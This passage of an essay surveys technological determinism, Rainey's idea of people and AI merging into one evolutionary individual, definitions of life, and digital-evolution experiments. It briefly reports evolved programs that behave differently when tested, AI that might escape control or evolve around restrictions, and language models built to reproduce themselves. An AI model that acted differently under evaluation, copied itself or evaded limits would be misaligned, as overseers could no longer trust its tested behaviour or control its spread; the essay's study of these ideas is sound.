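Kelly's book includes a chapter on Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against industrial society. Nye observes that Kelly agrees with Kaczynski that technology is a self-perpetuating whole but disagrees about whether that is bad. Kaczynski had learned much from Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and Protestant theologian who argued for the same view of technology, without resorting to violence, in *The Technological Society* (1954).

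Ellul used "technique" to mean every method that people have rationally worked out for efficiency, including administration, advertising and athletic training as well as machinery. He argued that technique directs its own development. Once someone has measured one method as more efficient than another, the decision is already made, and the person who supposedly makes it only records the result. Technique also grows without a plan, because each improvement creates problems and opportunities that call for more technique, and thousands of people contribute small steps without seeing where they lead.

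This argument is close to Butler's point about the man with the inferior engine, but it covers every kind of work, not just machines. It is most convincing where people agree on how to measure success and will lose to a rival if they ignore that measure, as in war or the manufacture of cheap standard goods. It is weaker where people disagree about what counts as better.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner took up Ellul's theme in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) but did not think technology had a will. He thought people gave up control by failing to pay attention. One of his main ideas is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they have. His later essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) contains an example. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that handled the fruit roughly, so breeders produced tougher, less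 tasty tomatoes for it. Only large farms could afford the machine, and it displaced small farmers and workers without anyone having to plot against them. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and Winner reports an estimated 32,000 lost jobs by the late 1970s.

Winner's version is easier to defend than Ellul's because it allows for exceptions. If people lose control of technology through inattention, they could in principle regain it by making decisions about it earlier and involving more of the people affected.

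### Historians who see choices

Many historians and sociologists deny that technology follows a path of its own. In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), the American historian George Basalla accepts that artefacts descend from earlier artefacts, but argues that there are far more novelties than people can use, and that people choose among them according to their needs, tastes and beliefs. One of his examples is the wheel. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but built no carts, because they had no draught animals. In the Near East, people had used carts for thousands of years, but camels largely replaced them between about the third and seventh centuries because camels were cheaper and did not need roads.

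In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published the best-known study of choice in design, about the bicycle of the 1870s and 1880s, whose rider sat above a huge front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and showed off their daring. Many women and older men considered it dangerous, and long skirts made it nearly impossible to ride. Pinch and Bijker argue that there were in effect two machines, and that neither group had the one correct view of the bicycle from which engineers could work out the best design.

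Inventors responded with tricycles, smaller front wheels and chains that drove the back wheel. The air-filled tyre of 1888 was at first meant to reduce vibration. Sporting cyclists did not mind vibration and laughed at the tyre until riders who used it started winning races. The cyclists then saw it as a way to go faster, which mattered a great deal to them. Pinch and Bijker estimate that the modern bicycle took 19 years, from 1879 to 1898, to become the settled form.

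The study explains well why the process took so long and why the tyre caught on, but it is less clear that a different kind of bicycle could have won. The low bicycle with a chain and air-filled tyres proved both safer and faster, and it has remained the standard around the world for more than a century, as Kelly would expect. Winner objected that studies like this one follow the groups with a say in a design and overlook people without one, such as the tomato pickers.

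### What simultaneous invention shows

Kelly's main evidence that technology follows a fixed course is that different people keep inventing the same things. In *Convergence*, a chapter of his 2010 book, he notes that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day in 1876, and that historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison. He concludes that the electric light bulb was inevitable, though its shape, filament and voltage were not.

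Surveys suggest that simultaneous discoveries are common. In his essay *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly cites a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, 62% of whom believed that someone else had anticipated their work at least once. Newer studies search the scientific literature automatically. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) identified 18,417 candidate papers and checked 80 of the most cited. It classified 64 as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of these the same authors had spread their findings over several papers, which left 34 that were independent.

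Kelly also relies on a statistical pattern. The psychologist Dean Simonton counted how many people had made each of 1,546 discoveries and found that the numbers fitted a Poisson distribution. This is what one would expect if many people each had a small, independent chance of making any given discovery. If the average number of discoverers is μ, the probability that a discovery has exactly *k* of them is:

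P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

Kelly takes the fit as a sign that inventors are interchangeable. But the formula also gives the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes. If possible discoveries average one discoverer each, about 37% have one, 18% have two, 6% have three, and 37% have none. For the share with none to fall below 1%, the average must exceed 4.6, and fewer than one discovery in twenty would then have a single discoverer. Scientists often drop a project when they learn that someone has finished it, so Kelly can reply that the lists leave out most duplicates. That may well be true, but then the recorded pattern cannot establish inevitability.

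The pattern itself is also in doubt. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined 12,564 influential papers and looked for groups that had displaced the same earlier work. They measured displacement by comparing later papers that cite only the new work with those that also cite its sources. In both this sample and Simonton's data, they found many more large groups than a Poisson distribution predicts. This suggests that discoverers are not independent and that some problems attract many researchers.

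Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. But they count papers as multiple discoveries only if the papers build on the same earlier paper, so every group they found had shared materials by definition. One of their examples is the structure of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, although Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's results.

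Shared prior knowledge also explains some of Kelly's best cases. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries worked out the same formula for whether a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself, although secrecy kept them apart. They had all trained in the same physics and started from the discovery of nuclear fission, which German chemists published in January 1939, so the formula was very likely to follow. Their agreement isn't evidence that fission itself had to be discovered when it was.

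The best test is a case in which the inventors had little in common. Kelly describes blowguns from the Amazon and Borneo. In both places, people used poisoned darts padded with fibre and held the pipe with both hands near the mouth. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) discusses the Bernoulli numbers, which appeared almost simultaneously in Japan and Europe in the early eighteenth century, in books by Seki Takakazu and Jakob Bernoulli. Both men wanted a general formula for sums such as 1³ + 2³ + 3³ + ..., and any correct formula contains those numbers. In both cases, the problem and the laws of nature or mathematics were enough to produce the same answer. This supports Kelly's view of individual solutions, but it does not show that everyone will face the same problems in the same order.

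For the order, Kelly compared 53 prehistoric inventions in Africa, western Eurasia and a region combining East Asia with Australia. He reports a correlation of 0.93 between their sequences, falling to 0.85 with the Americas included. These numbers sound decisive, but a loose sequence can produce them. Suppose that 52 inventions belong to four broad eras of 13 each, and that the eras always come in the same order while the order within each era is random. The expected rank correlation between two regions is then:

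1 − (13² − 1) / (52² − 1) ≈ 0.94

With only three eras, it would still be about 0.89. Kelly's result therefore fits a history in which fire comes well before metalworking but the order of much else varies. His list also includes only inventions that all three regions made.

Even a strong tendency at each step does not guarantee a fixed course. If each of twenty independent steps had a 95% chance of repeating in a rerun of history, the whole sequence would repeat only about 36% of the time. Different routes can lead to the same invention, so the result is more predictable than the route. But some inventions come long after they become possible. The science writer Matt Ridley gives the example of the wheeled suitcase, for which Bernard Sadow sought a patent in 1970, although people had long had both wheels and suitcases.

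In another essay on The Technium, Kelly distinguishes two meanings of "inevitable". The trivial one is that someone will eventually build a prototype of almost anything, and the more substantial one is that an invention is bound to come into wide use. Simultaneous invention is evidence only for the trivial sense, but machines could displace people only if they came into very wide use. The wheeled figures of ancient Mexico show that people can have the wheel for centuries without using it for transport.

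Kelly also admits that the form an inevitable invention takes often matters more to people than its arrival. On his account, artificial intelligence could be as inevitable as the light bulb, but people would still decide whether it obeys, who owns it and whether it can copy itself.

### What "wants" can mean without a mind

Kelly says in his essay on the subject that the technium is not conscious and that its wants are tendencies, like that of a badly tuned engine to stall. Nye writes that historians of technology would almost unanimously deny that technology wants anything, but this partly misses Kelly's meaning.

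"Want" can mean something between a river's tendency and a person's desire. A thermostat has no mind, but it turns the heating up when someone opens a window and so keeps bringing the room back to the same temperature. If technology wanted greater complexity in this sense, then when one route to it was blocked, development would shift to another. Kelly has something like this in mind when he cites Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which held for decades through wars, recessions and changes of method. But people who wanted faster chips kept the trend going. Chip companies knew about it and planned their research to keep up with it, and customers paid for the results.

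To show that the technium has wants of its own, Kelly would have to separate them from the wants of the people in it. He says the ideal method would be to compare many alien civilisations, but admits that we have only one technium to study. The two kinds of wants could become easier to tell apart if machines began to choose research projects and build things for other machines. A trend that continued after people stopped wanting it would be good evidence for Kelly's view.

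### Whether biological evolution has a direction

Kelly also infers a direction in technology from the direction he sees in life, and he acknowledges that readers have to accept a direction in life to be persuaded of one in technology. Biologists have abandoned orthogenesis in Teilhard's sense. Horses used to be the standard example, because museums arranged their fossils in a line from small animals with several toes to large ones with a single hoof. Further fossils showed that horse evolution had many branches, some of which led to smaller horses.

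The most complex organisms have nevertheless become more complex over billions of years. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that this needs no drive towards complexity, because life began about as simple as it could be and so could at first change only by becoming more complex. Suppose eight lineages start at level 1, the lowest possible. At each step, half the lineages at each level rise one level and the other half fall one, except that at level 1 the other half stay where they are. After three steps, three lineages are at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and one at level 4. The average has doubled and the maximum has quadrupled, although no lineage above level 1 was ever more likely to rise than to fall.

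Gould's explanation predicts that simple organisms will remain common, and bacteria have. But Dawkins replied that arms races can push evolution in one direction for long periods, as when predators and prey keep making each other faster. Distantly related animals have also evolved similar solutions to the same problems, such as the camera-like eyes of octopuses and mammals. Like the blowguns, these similarities are evidence that few designs work well, and they are compatible with evolution having no overall goal.

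Technology shows the pattern Gould described, since people still make flint arrowheads as well as microchips. But its steps are not random. Arthur notes that the first jet engines were quite simple and that modern ones have tens of thousands of parts. Engineers added most of those parts to get more power or to prevent failures.

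## The view that people and machines will merge

Clarke, Hendrycks and Boudry disagree about whether machines will displace people, but all three treat people and machines as separate populations. Other writers expect the two to become a single evolving unit. If they are right, human survival and replacement are not the only possible outcomes, because neither people nor machines would continue without the other. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has developed this idea furthest. Ray Kurzweil's better-known version describes a different process, in which individuals choose to extend their own minds with machines.

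### How two microbes became one organism

Rainey's model is the eukaryotic cell, the complex cell that makes up animals, plants and fungi. It arose when a bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, a microbe that looks much like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Quanta Magazine's *Meet the Eukaryote, the First Cell to Get Organized* (2024) describes a family that the archaeon probably belonged to. Researchers found the family's DNA in samples from Loki's Castle, a deep-sea vent, and some of the genes resembled those of complex cells.

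According to *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, the bacterium could have been a parasite that got trapped, or its host could have farmed it, so the arrangement may not have begun as cooperation. Either way, the two came to reproduce only together. Mitochondria cannot live outside the cell, nearly all complex cells depend on them, and a dividing cell passes some to each daughter. A cell with a good combination of partners leaves more descendants, which inherit the combination, so natural selection acts on the whole cell.

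Biologists call this kind of merger, which produces a new individual, a transition in individuality. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes unions of relatives, such as the cells of an animal, from unions of unlike partners, such as the archaeon and the bacterium. He thinks people are extremely unlikely ever to form a colony like a beehive, in which nearly everyone gives up having children, but he considers a union of people with AI much more likely.

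The merger that produced the eukaryotic cell suggests that such unions are rare. Nautilus' *The Unique Merger That Made You (and Ewe, and Yew)* points out that this cell arose only once in more than three billion years, whereas multicellular organisms have evolved dozens of times. But other mergers may have failed and left no trace, and bacteria have often settled permanently inside complex cells since then.

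### Making a pair evolve as a unit

A pair cannot evolve as a unit until it reproduces as one, but joint reproduction itself has to evolve. Rainey proposes that outside conditions can hold the pair together at first, like scaffolding. He illustrates this with an experiment on two strains of a bacterium that differed only in color, one glowing red and the other green. The green strain turned out to grow faster.

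Sixty small wells each started with an equal mixture of two partners, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours, the experimenters kept the 30 wells closest to yellow and started two new wells from each, using about 100 cells per new well. After 35 rounds, the mixtures were still yellow, because selection among whole communities had overcome the green partner's advantage. When the experimenters chose the 30 wells at random instead, green took over in every well.

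The experiment did not show the strains coming to depend on each other, and the mixtures lasted because people kept selecting them. Rainey expects dependence to evolve if the selection continues. He cites a mathematical model in which the partners evolved ways to correct the balance between them, and the mixture stayed stable even without the scaffolding.

### AI as an inheritance

Rainey suggests that a law could provide the scaffolding for people and AI. It would require everyone to own an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Because children also inherit their parents' genes, each child and device together would resemble a parent and that parent's device, even though the AI was never part of anyone's body. Rainey thinks copying from one parent would work best, by analogy with mitochondria, which would probably conflict and harm the offspring if they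 came from both parents.

Selection can act on a person and an AI as a pair only if the AI passes from parent to child. Suppose that one family in ten has an AI assistant that leads its users to have three children instead of two. If every child gets a copy of the mother's assistant, 30 out of every 210 children (14%) will have it, as will 20% of the next generation. If children instead get whatever assistant is on the market, the extra births do not make this one more common.

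The process would also be slow. Even an assistant that led to 50% more children would need six generations, or about 150 years, to spread to a majority. One that led to 10% more would need 24 generations, or about 600 years. Software changes much faster than that, and a company that updates every device at once removes the differences between families that selection depends on. Rainey called such transitions "imminently realizable" in 2023, but only the copying rule could be introduced soon.

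Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, described a different possibility in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2025. In the opening of their paper, which Bownds (2025) reprints in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they imagine an AI spread throughout society that does not reproduce but learns from people and shapes them in turn. According to the summary in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people might handle reproduction and supply energy while AI served as the hub for information.

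People make AI, whereas the archaeon did not make the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, calls a transition autogenic if something a lineage produced becomes part of what parents pass on to their offspring. Such products can also evolve separately from the lineage that made them. For example, a facial cancer of Tasmanian devils began as one animal's cells and now spreads from animal to animal, evolving as a separate and harmful population. An AI that escaped human control would resemble this cancer more than a mitochondrion.

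### Rainey's test

People and AI would count as one evolutionary individual only if variation, heredity and reproduction occurred at the level of the composite, meaning the person and the AI together. These are roughly Lewontin's conditions, applied to pairs. Rainey considers three routes:

- AI systems persist and influence people without reproducing. This fails the test however powerful the systems are, because they affect which people leave descendants but do not produce new composites.
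- AI systems reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people. This can meet the test if human families and AI lineages stay together over the generations. If the AI moves freely between users, it has heredity of its own but the pair has none.
- Parents pass AI on to their children. This is the clearest way to meet the test, provided the copying is reliable.

The AI imagined in the 2025 paper does not reproduce, so by this test it could help make a new individual possible but would not create one. If a single system served all of humanity, there would be only one composite, and selection would have no variants to act on. Bownds takes the paper to suggest that different cultures, each combined with AI, might compete. That would supply variation, but Rainey observed in 2023 that human societies do not produce offspring societies the way beehives produce new hives.

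The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) is also more cautious than the 2023 paper. It sets out how biologists could recognise a merger but does not predict one.

### Phones, tutors and matchmakers

Parents often hand down old phones with the apps still installed, which Rainey sees as the beginnings of inheritance. But the practice is too unreliable to meet his test. A child can delete the apps or copy a friend's choices instead, and people without phones can still have children.

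A tutoring system might shape a child much more deeply than a phone does, but whether it counts as part of a composite depends on how the child got it. If a school gives every pupil the same tutor, the tutor is part of the child's surroundings, like the school building. It could become part of a composite if parents passed on the tutor that had taught them, with everything it had learned about the family, and their children later did the same.

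AI can influence who has children with whom without merging with people. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology notes that AI systems already influence people's choice of partner. A dating app could change human evolution by finding partners for some kinds of people more often than others. But the children of couples it matches do not inherit the app, which spreads by attracting customers. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions allow people to reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system. People's reproduction would then depend on the AI, but the composite of person and AI would still not reproduce unless each new family also received its own version of the AI.

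The test may be too broad. Children usually get their language, and often their religion, from their parents, and some religions encourage large families. A person together with a religion can therefore vary, reproduce and inherit, but few biologists would call the two a single organism. Rainey himself says language has influenced human evolution without creating a new individual. Some researchers are more willing to include culture. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried Rainey's 2023 paper, describes a proposal that closed human groups and their cultures formed higher-level units more than half a million years ago.

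Rainey argues that AI is different from older tools such as hammers because it can learn from its user and respond immediately. That is a good reason to expect people to come to depend on AI faster than they did on older tools, but it does not affect whether the pair reproduces. A stricter test would require that neither partner can reproduce without the other, as in the eukaryotic cell. People can have children without AI, although AI already depends on people.

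Companies might become composites sooner than families. Companies vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that if a firm's AI system held its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, people could copy the system to start a similar firm with new staff. Franchises already do something like this with manuals. Such firms could multiply within months, and competition would probably favour those whose employees followed the AI's routines. But these firms would recruit people rather than reproduce together with them, so they could replace their staff with machines if that became cheaper.

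### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI by choice. "We will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045," he writes in his 2024 book, as quoted in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*. In another passage, quoted in Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, he says that "the AIs will become part of us" and that whatever they do will therefore be our own doing.

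Merging with machines is not a transition in the biological sense. If a woman extends her mind with an implant, her children are still born without one. The children may buy their own, but then implants spread through sales, as spectacles do, regardless of how many children their owners have. People go on reproducing as they did before. Kurzweil's idea is closer to the view in *Erewhon* that machines are extra limbs.

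He describes a merger of minds, and Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, offers a way to judge it. Shi argues that a group can evolve as a unit without thinking as one, and that a person and a machine can become more mentally integrated without forming a new unit of selection. To count as one mind in Shi's strongest sense, the person and machine would have to keep a shared record of events over time, use it for many purposes, and each be able to correct it. A navigation app does not meet this standard, even if its user depends on it. Shi finds that AI commonly supports human thinking today, but nobody has shown it to be part of a shared mind.

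Even if people merged their minds with machines, the machines might still replace them. If a machine extended someone's mind a millionfold, the original brain would supply only about a millionth of the total capacity. The person might still be in charge if the brain kept setting the goals. But PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* objects that software we neither understand nor control would dominate our brains. In that case, the machine could gradually replace the person.

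### What a partner can lose

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion probably had thousands of genes, according to *Multiple origins of endosymbionts in Chlorellaceae with no reductive effects*. Human mitochondria have 37. The rest disappeared or moved to the nucleus, which now controls most of what mitochondria do. *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* attributes the loss to competition among the bacteria inside each cell, since those with less DNA could usually copy themselves faster.

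Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, but nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees control to the partner that starts a merger. If AI were better at coordinating the composite, selection could subordinate people even though they had made the AI. Hochberg, quoted by the Max Planck Institute, says that such a change need not be threatening, because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But a stable whole can include parts that have lost nearly all their independence. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Hochberg and Rainey want people to steer the process so that they keep their agency.

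People would be unlikely to lose genes as mitochondria did, because people do not compete to copy themselves quickly inside a larger body. They could lose skills much sooner, perhaps within a generation, if they left remembering, planning and deciding to AI. A society can relearn skills from books and teachers, whereas a mitochondrion cannot recover lost genes. But relearning takes time, and people who could not survive a long interruption in access to AI would have little chance to do it. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* notes that partners that fully depend on each other typically lose the ability to live apart.

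A partner that cannot leave may also have to accept poor terms. Hendrycks cites the algae that live inside corals as an example of an unequal partnership, in which the algae get protection and the materials they need for photosynthesis. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* reports that free-living algae double their numbers in three days, while those inside corals take 70 to 100 days. The algae inside corals give their host about 95% of what they produce by photosynthesis, and the coral keeps them short of nitrogen.

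Exploitation can also go the other way. In *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026) model partners that cannot live apart and find that selection usually favours the smaller partner exploiting the host it lives in. This is most likely when the smaller partners are numerous, change quickly and can move between hosts, though the two sides often reach a stalemate. AI fits this description better than people do, since it exists in many copies, changes fast and spreads easily between users. People might therefore end up as exploited hosts instead of absorbed parts.

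The effect of a merger on people would depend partly on how the AI spreads. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, report that transmission from parent to offspring favours mutual benefit. If AI assistants passed only from parents to their children, selection would act against assistants that left their users childless. This would align the two partners' reproduction but not their welfare, because an assistant that pressed people to have more children than they wanted would spread faster than one that respected their wishes.

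Hendrycks argues that reciprocity protects people only while they have something to offer, and this doubt applies to a merger too. Cells keep their mitochondria because they need the energy, but if machines could work and multiply more efficiently without people, selection would favour machines that abandoned the partnership. Hendrycks suggests making the spread of AI depend heavily on people, but warns that AIs may eventually evolve a way around such a restriction.

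## Whether a machine can be alive

Butler placed machines in a new kingdom of life, and Kelly counted technology as a seventh. In *A New Form Of Life* (2026), William Haseltine, a former Harvard Medical School professor who founded several biotechnology companies, claims that AI is alive by any working definition that draws on biology. This is hard to check, because biologists have never agreed on a definition. *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) collects 135 definitions. Even the best-known ones differ on whether viruses and mules are alive, so it helps to test them on familiar cases before applying them to machines.

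### Four definitions of life

NASA's working definition, which the American biochemist Gerald Joyce published in 1994, describes life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". The word "chemical" excludes software, whatever it does. Arend Hintze of Dalarna University in Sweden thinks the word only reflects what life on Earth happens to be made of. Hintze drops it in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which lets experiments address whether software is alive.

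The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the concept of autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making", in 1972. An autopoietic system continuously produces its own parts, and *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) adds that it produces the boundary separating it from its surroundings. In a cell, enzymes make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) contrasts this with a car factory, which makes cars rather than more factories. The definition does not mention reproduction or evolution.

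A third approach defines life as metabolism, the use of energy and materials from outside to keep a system in order. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger gave a well-known version in 1944. In its broad form, the definition includes a candle flame, which melts wax, draws it up the wick and keeps its shape while gases stream through it. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023) explains that a flame, unlike an organism, does not build the structures that sustain it, such as its wick. An organism uses some of its energy to build structures, such as enzymes and membranes, that direct the flow of energy and so keep the process going. A strict definition of metabolism requires a system to build such structures, which brings the definition close to autopoiesis.

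Haseltine's definition has four parts: reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy. It does not require cells or carbon.

| Case | NASA | Autopoiesis | Metabolism | Haseltine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Disputed: it evolves, but only by using cells | No: the cell makes its parts | No | Yes |
| Mule | Not by itself: it is nearly always sterile | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Flame | No: it spreads but has no heredity | No | Only in the broad sense | No |
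| Computer worm | No: it is not chemical | No | No | Not usually: its copies are identical |
| Deployed language model | No: it is not chemical | No: people and factories make its parts | Disputed in the broad sense, no in the strict sense | Yes, according to Haseltine |

A mule eats, heals and dies, and is generally considered alive even though it is almost always sterile. Supporters of evolutionary definitions can reply that populations evolve and individuals do not, so an individual is alive if it comes from an evolving population. This reply is reasonable, but it must also apply to machines. A chatbot that never has a successor could then count as alive if it came from an evolving line of models.

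A computer worm, a program that spreads through networks without anyone opening a file, seems more independent than a chatbot. But like most computer viruses, it makes exact copies, so it does not evolve by itself.

Hintze's assessment of language models is more favorable than the table's. He says they come close to autopoiesis because they already write code and training data that developers use to build further models. But a model that writes training data makes only one part of what its successor needs. People and other machines make the chips, the power supply and the building, and the model does nothing to maintain the file that stores it.

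Haseltine's definition is the easiest to meet and the least precise. He writes that a living system "selects from among those variants", but a rabbit does not choose which of its offspring survive, so this definition too has to apply to populations. AI systems vary and undergo selection, as Hendrycks argued, but so do the web browsers in his example, which also use electricity. If the definition allows people to do the copying and choosing, then Internet Explorer was once alive, and if it doesn't, it rules out today's deployed models as well as browsers.

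### Tierra and Avida

Experiments can show whether programs evolve without anyone choosing which ones survive. Around 1990 the American ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a self-copying program 80 instructions long and released it into Tierra, the simulation that Boudry and Friederich cite. Random errors altered some of the copies. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, usually starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors.

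Shorter programs could copy themselves faster, and soon a parasite of 45 instructions appeared. It had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. Parasites multiplied until hosts became scarce, and then declined. Some hosts evolved resistance. "Hyper-parasites" also evolved, which took over the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. Ray had not programmed any of these strategies.

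Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processor time when they do calculations. Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used it in 2003 to test whether evolution could build a complex function out of simple ones. The target, a logic function called EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they match. The only logic operation available was NAND, which Arthur and Polak also started from. The shortest known program for EQU needed 19 instructions.

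The researchers started 50 populations of 3,600 programs each from an ancestor that could copy itself but could not perform any logic function. When programs earned processor time for eight simpler functions as well as for EQU, a more complex one, 23 of the 50 populations evolved EQU. When programs were rewarded only for EQU, no population evolved it. Evolution could therefore produce a complex ability, but only when simpler, useful abilities led up to it.

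Tierra and Avida both meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and in Tierra no breeder chose which programs should copy themselves. But a person wrote the first replicator in each, so the two systems show how evolution proceeds once it has started. In Avida, the experimenters also decided which abilities to reward.

### Replicators from random programs

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, left out the hand-written ancestor. They filled a digital "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Ten of the 256 possible bytes were commands, for example to move along the string or copy a byte, and the rest mostly did nothing. In each round, the system did the following:

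1. It paired programs at random and joined each pair into one string of 128 bytes.
2. It ran the joined string, which could overwrite any part of itself.
3. It cut the string in half and returned both halves to the soup.

The rules didn't reward copying, but if a program happened to copy itself over its partner, two copies went back into the soup, and each could do the same to its next partner. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within about 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often when the team turned off random mutation, which suggested that the main cause was the programs' changes to one another.

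To find out whether the replicators had been there from the start, the team ran another 1,000 soups for only 128 rounds. Replicators took over three of them. A single hand-written replicator added at the start took over within 128 rounds 22% of the time. Most replicators therefore probably arose during the longer runs, though some early ones may have died out before they could spread.

The result depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator the team could write took 60 bytes, and in a modified version it took 25. Neither soup produced a replicator in billions of program runs, although hand-written ones often took over when the team added them. Length matters because longer strings are much less likely to appear by chance. A particular string of 4 bytes appears at a given place in random code about once in 4 billion tries, and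 one of 25 bytes about once in 10⁶⁰, though many different strings might work as replicators.

In July 2026 a Google team that included some of the same researchers revised part of the explanation. The 2024 experiment had detected replicators only once they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, wrote a test that could identify a single replicator, and counted how many programs they had to check on average before finding one:

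| Method | Programs checked |
|---|---|
| Letting programs interact in the soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, every byte equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, half the bytes commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |

With a good mixture of bytes, random sampling found replicators about 50 times as fast as the soup did. The team used its knowledge of the language to choose that mixture, so the result did not come from chance alone. For example, it added the number 64 because a program has to copy itself exactly 64 places along. When every byte was equally likely, the soup was about six times as fast as random sampling. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators, but that replicators need it to spread.

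### Reproduction and problem-solving together

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which programs had to evolve both reproduction and a skill. The researchers divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs among 32 grids and gave each grid a different polynomial to calculate, such as a quadratic. The programs were in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. A program that gave correct answers for three inputs became up to about three times as likely to run alongside another program, but it spread only if it could also copy itself. Avida, by contrast, supplies an instruction for copying.

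The first successful replicators needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could calculate, so the number of solved polynomials fell. Later, replicators appeared that used a built-in command to copy a whole block of memory. They needed only a few bytes, which left room for calculation, and they survived mutations better. After they took over, the number of solved polynomials grew.

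The researchers also lowered a program's chances the more steps it used during the test, and many programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently during tests. One memory slot almost always held a nonzero number during a test and always held zero when programs interacted. Some programs stopped early only if the slot was nonzero, which saved steps in the test without interrupting their own copying. This was harmless, but it shows that selection can lead even 32-byte programs with no motives to distinguish a test from other situations.

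Programs solved the harder polynomials only when there was contact between the grids. When 5% of partners came from anywhere in the population, programs that had evolved on easy problems could spread to grids with harder ones. Separate populations, each as large as all 32 grids combined and given only one polynomial, solved at most the 15 easiest. As in Avida, simple solutions served as steps towards complex ones.

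### Why the novelty runs out

None of these systems has kept producing new kinds of organism as life on Earth has. Researchers in artificial life call this ability open-ended evolution and regard achieving it as one of their main unsolved problems. Tierra produced a burst of parasites and defences, but after that its programs mostly changed in minor ways. Cicala and colleagues report a ceiling on the complexity of their programs, which they attribute to the 32-byte limit and to the programs having no way to cooperate on a problem.

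A larger memory might raise that ceiling without removing it. Living things keep creating new opportunities for one another. Trees, for example, provided habitats for climbing animals, insects and fungi that could not have existed before. In Avida and the polynomial experiment, by contrast, the researchers wrote the list of useful tasks, so a population could run out of new ones to achieve.

Digital organisms could still be alive despite this stalling, since none of the four definitions requires endless novelty. Bacteria that stayed the same for a billion years would still be alive. The stalling is stronger evidence against predictions that machines left to evolve by themselves would keep improving. AI systems that work in the human world would face a much richer environment than Tierra's programs did, so they might not stall.

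### Language models that reproduce

Hintze tested whether language models themselves could reproduce and evolve. An AI agent can copy the file that holds its model, but an exact copy brings no variation, so nothing evolves. Hintze instead used an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann's, in which a machine follows a description to build its offspring and also passes the description on. The cycle has three steps:

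1. The experimental software prompts the model with "Let there be life!", and the model writes out a string of text, its genome.
2. The software runs the genome as a program, which builds a new model and trains it to reproduce the same genome.
3. The software prompts the new model in the same way. Any mistakes in what it writes are mutations.

The simplest genome was 1,791 bytes long. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and sampled 20 genomes from each model. Each time, 14 or 15 were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal. One mutant, for example, saved its offspring under the wrong file name. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which computers ignore when they run a program. In one viable mutant, the word "ever" had turned into "evs.", and all 20 of its children inherited the change.

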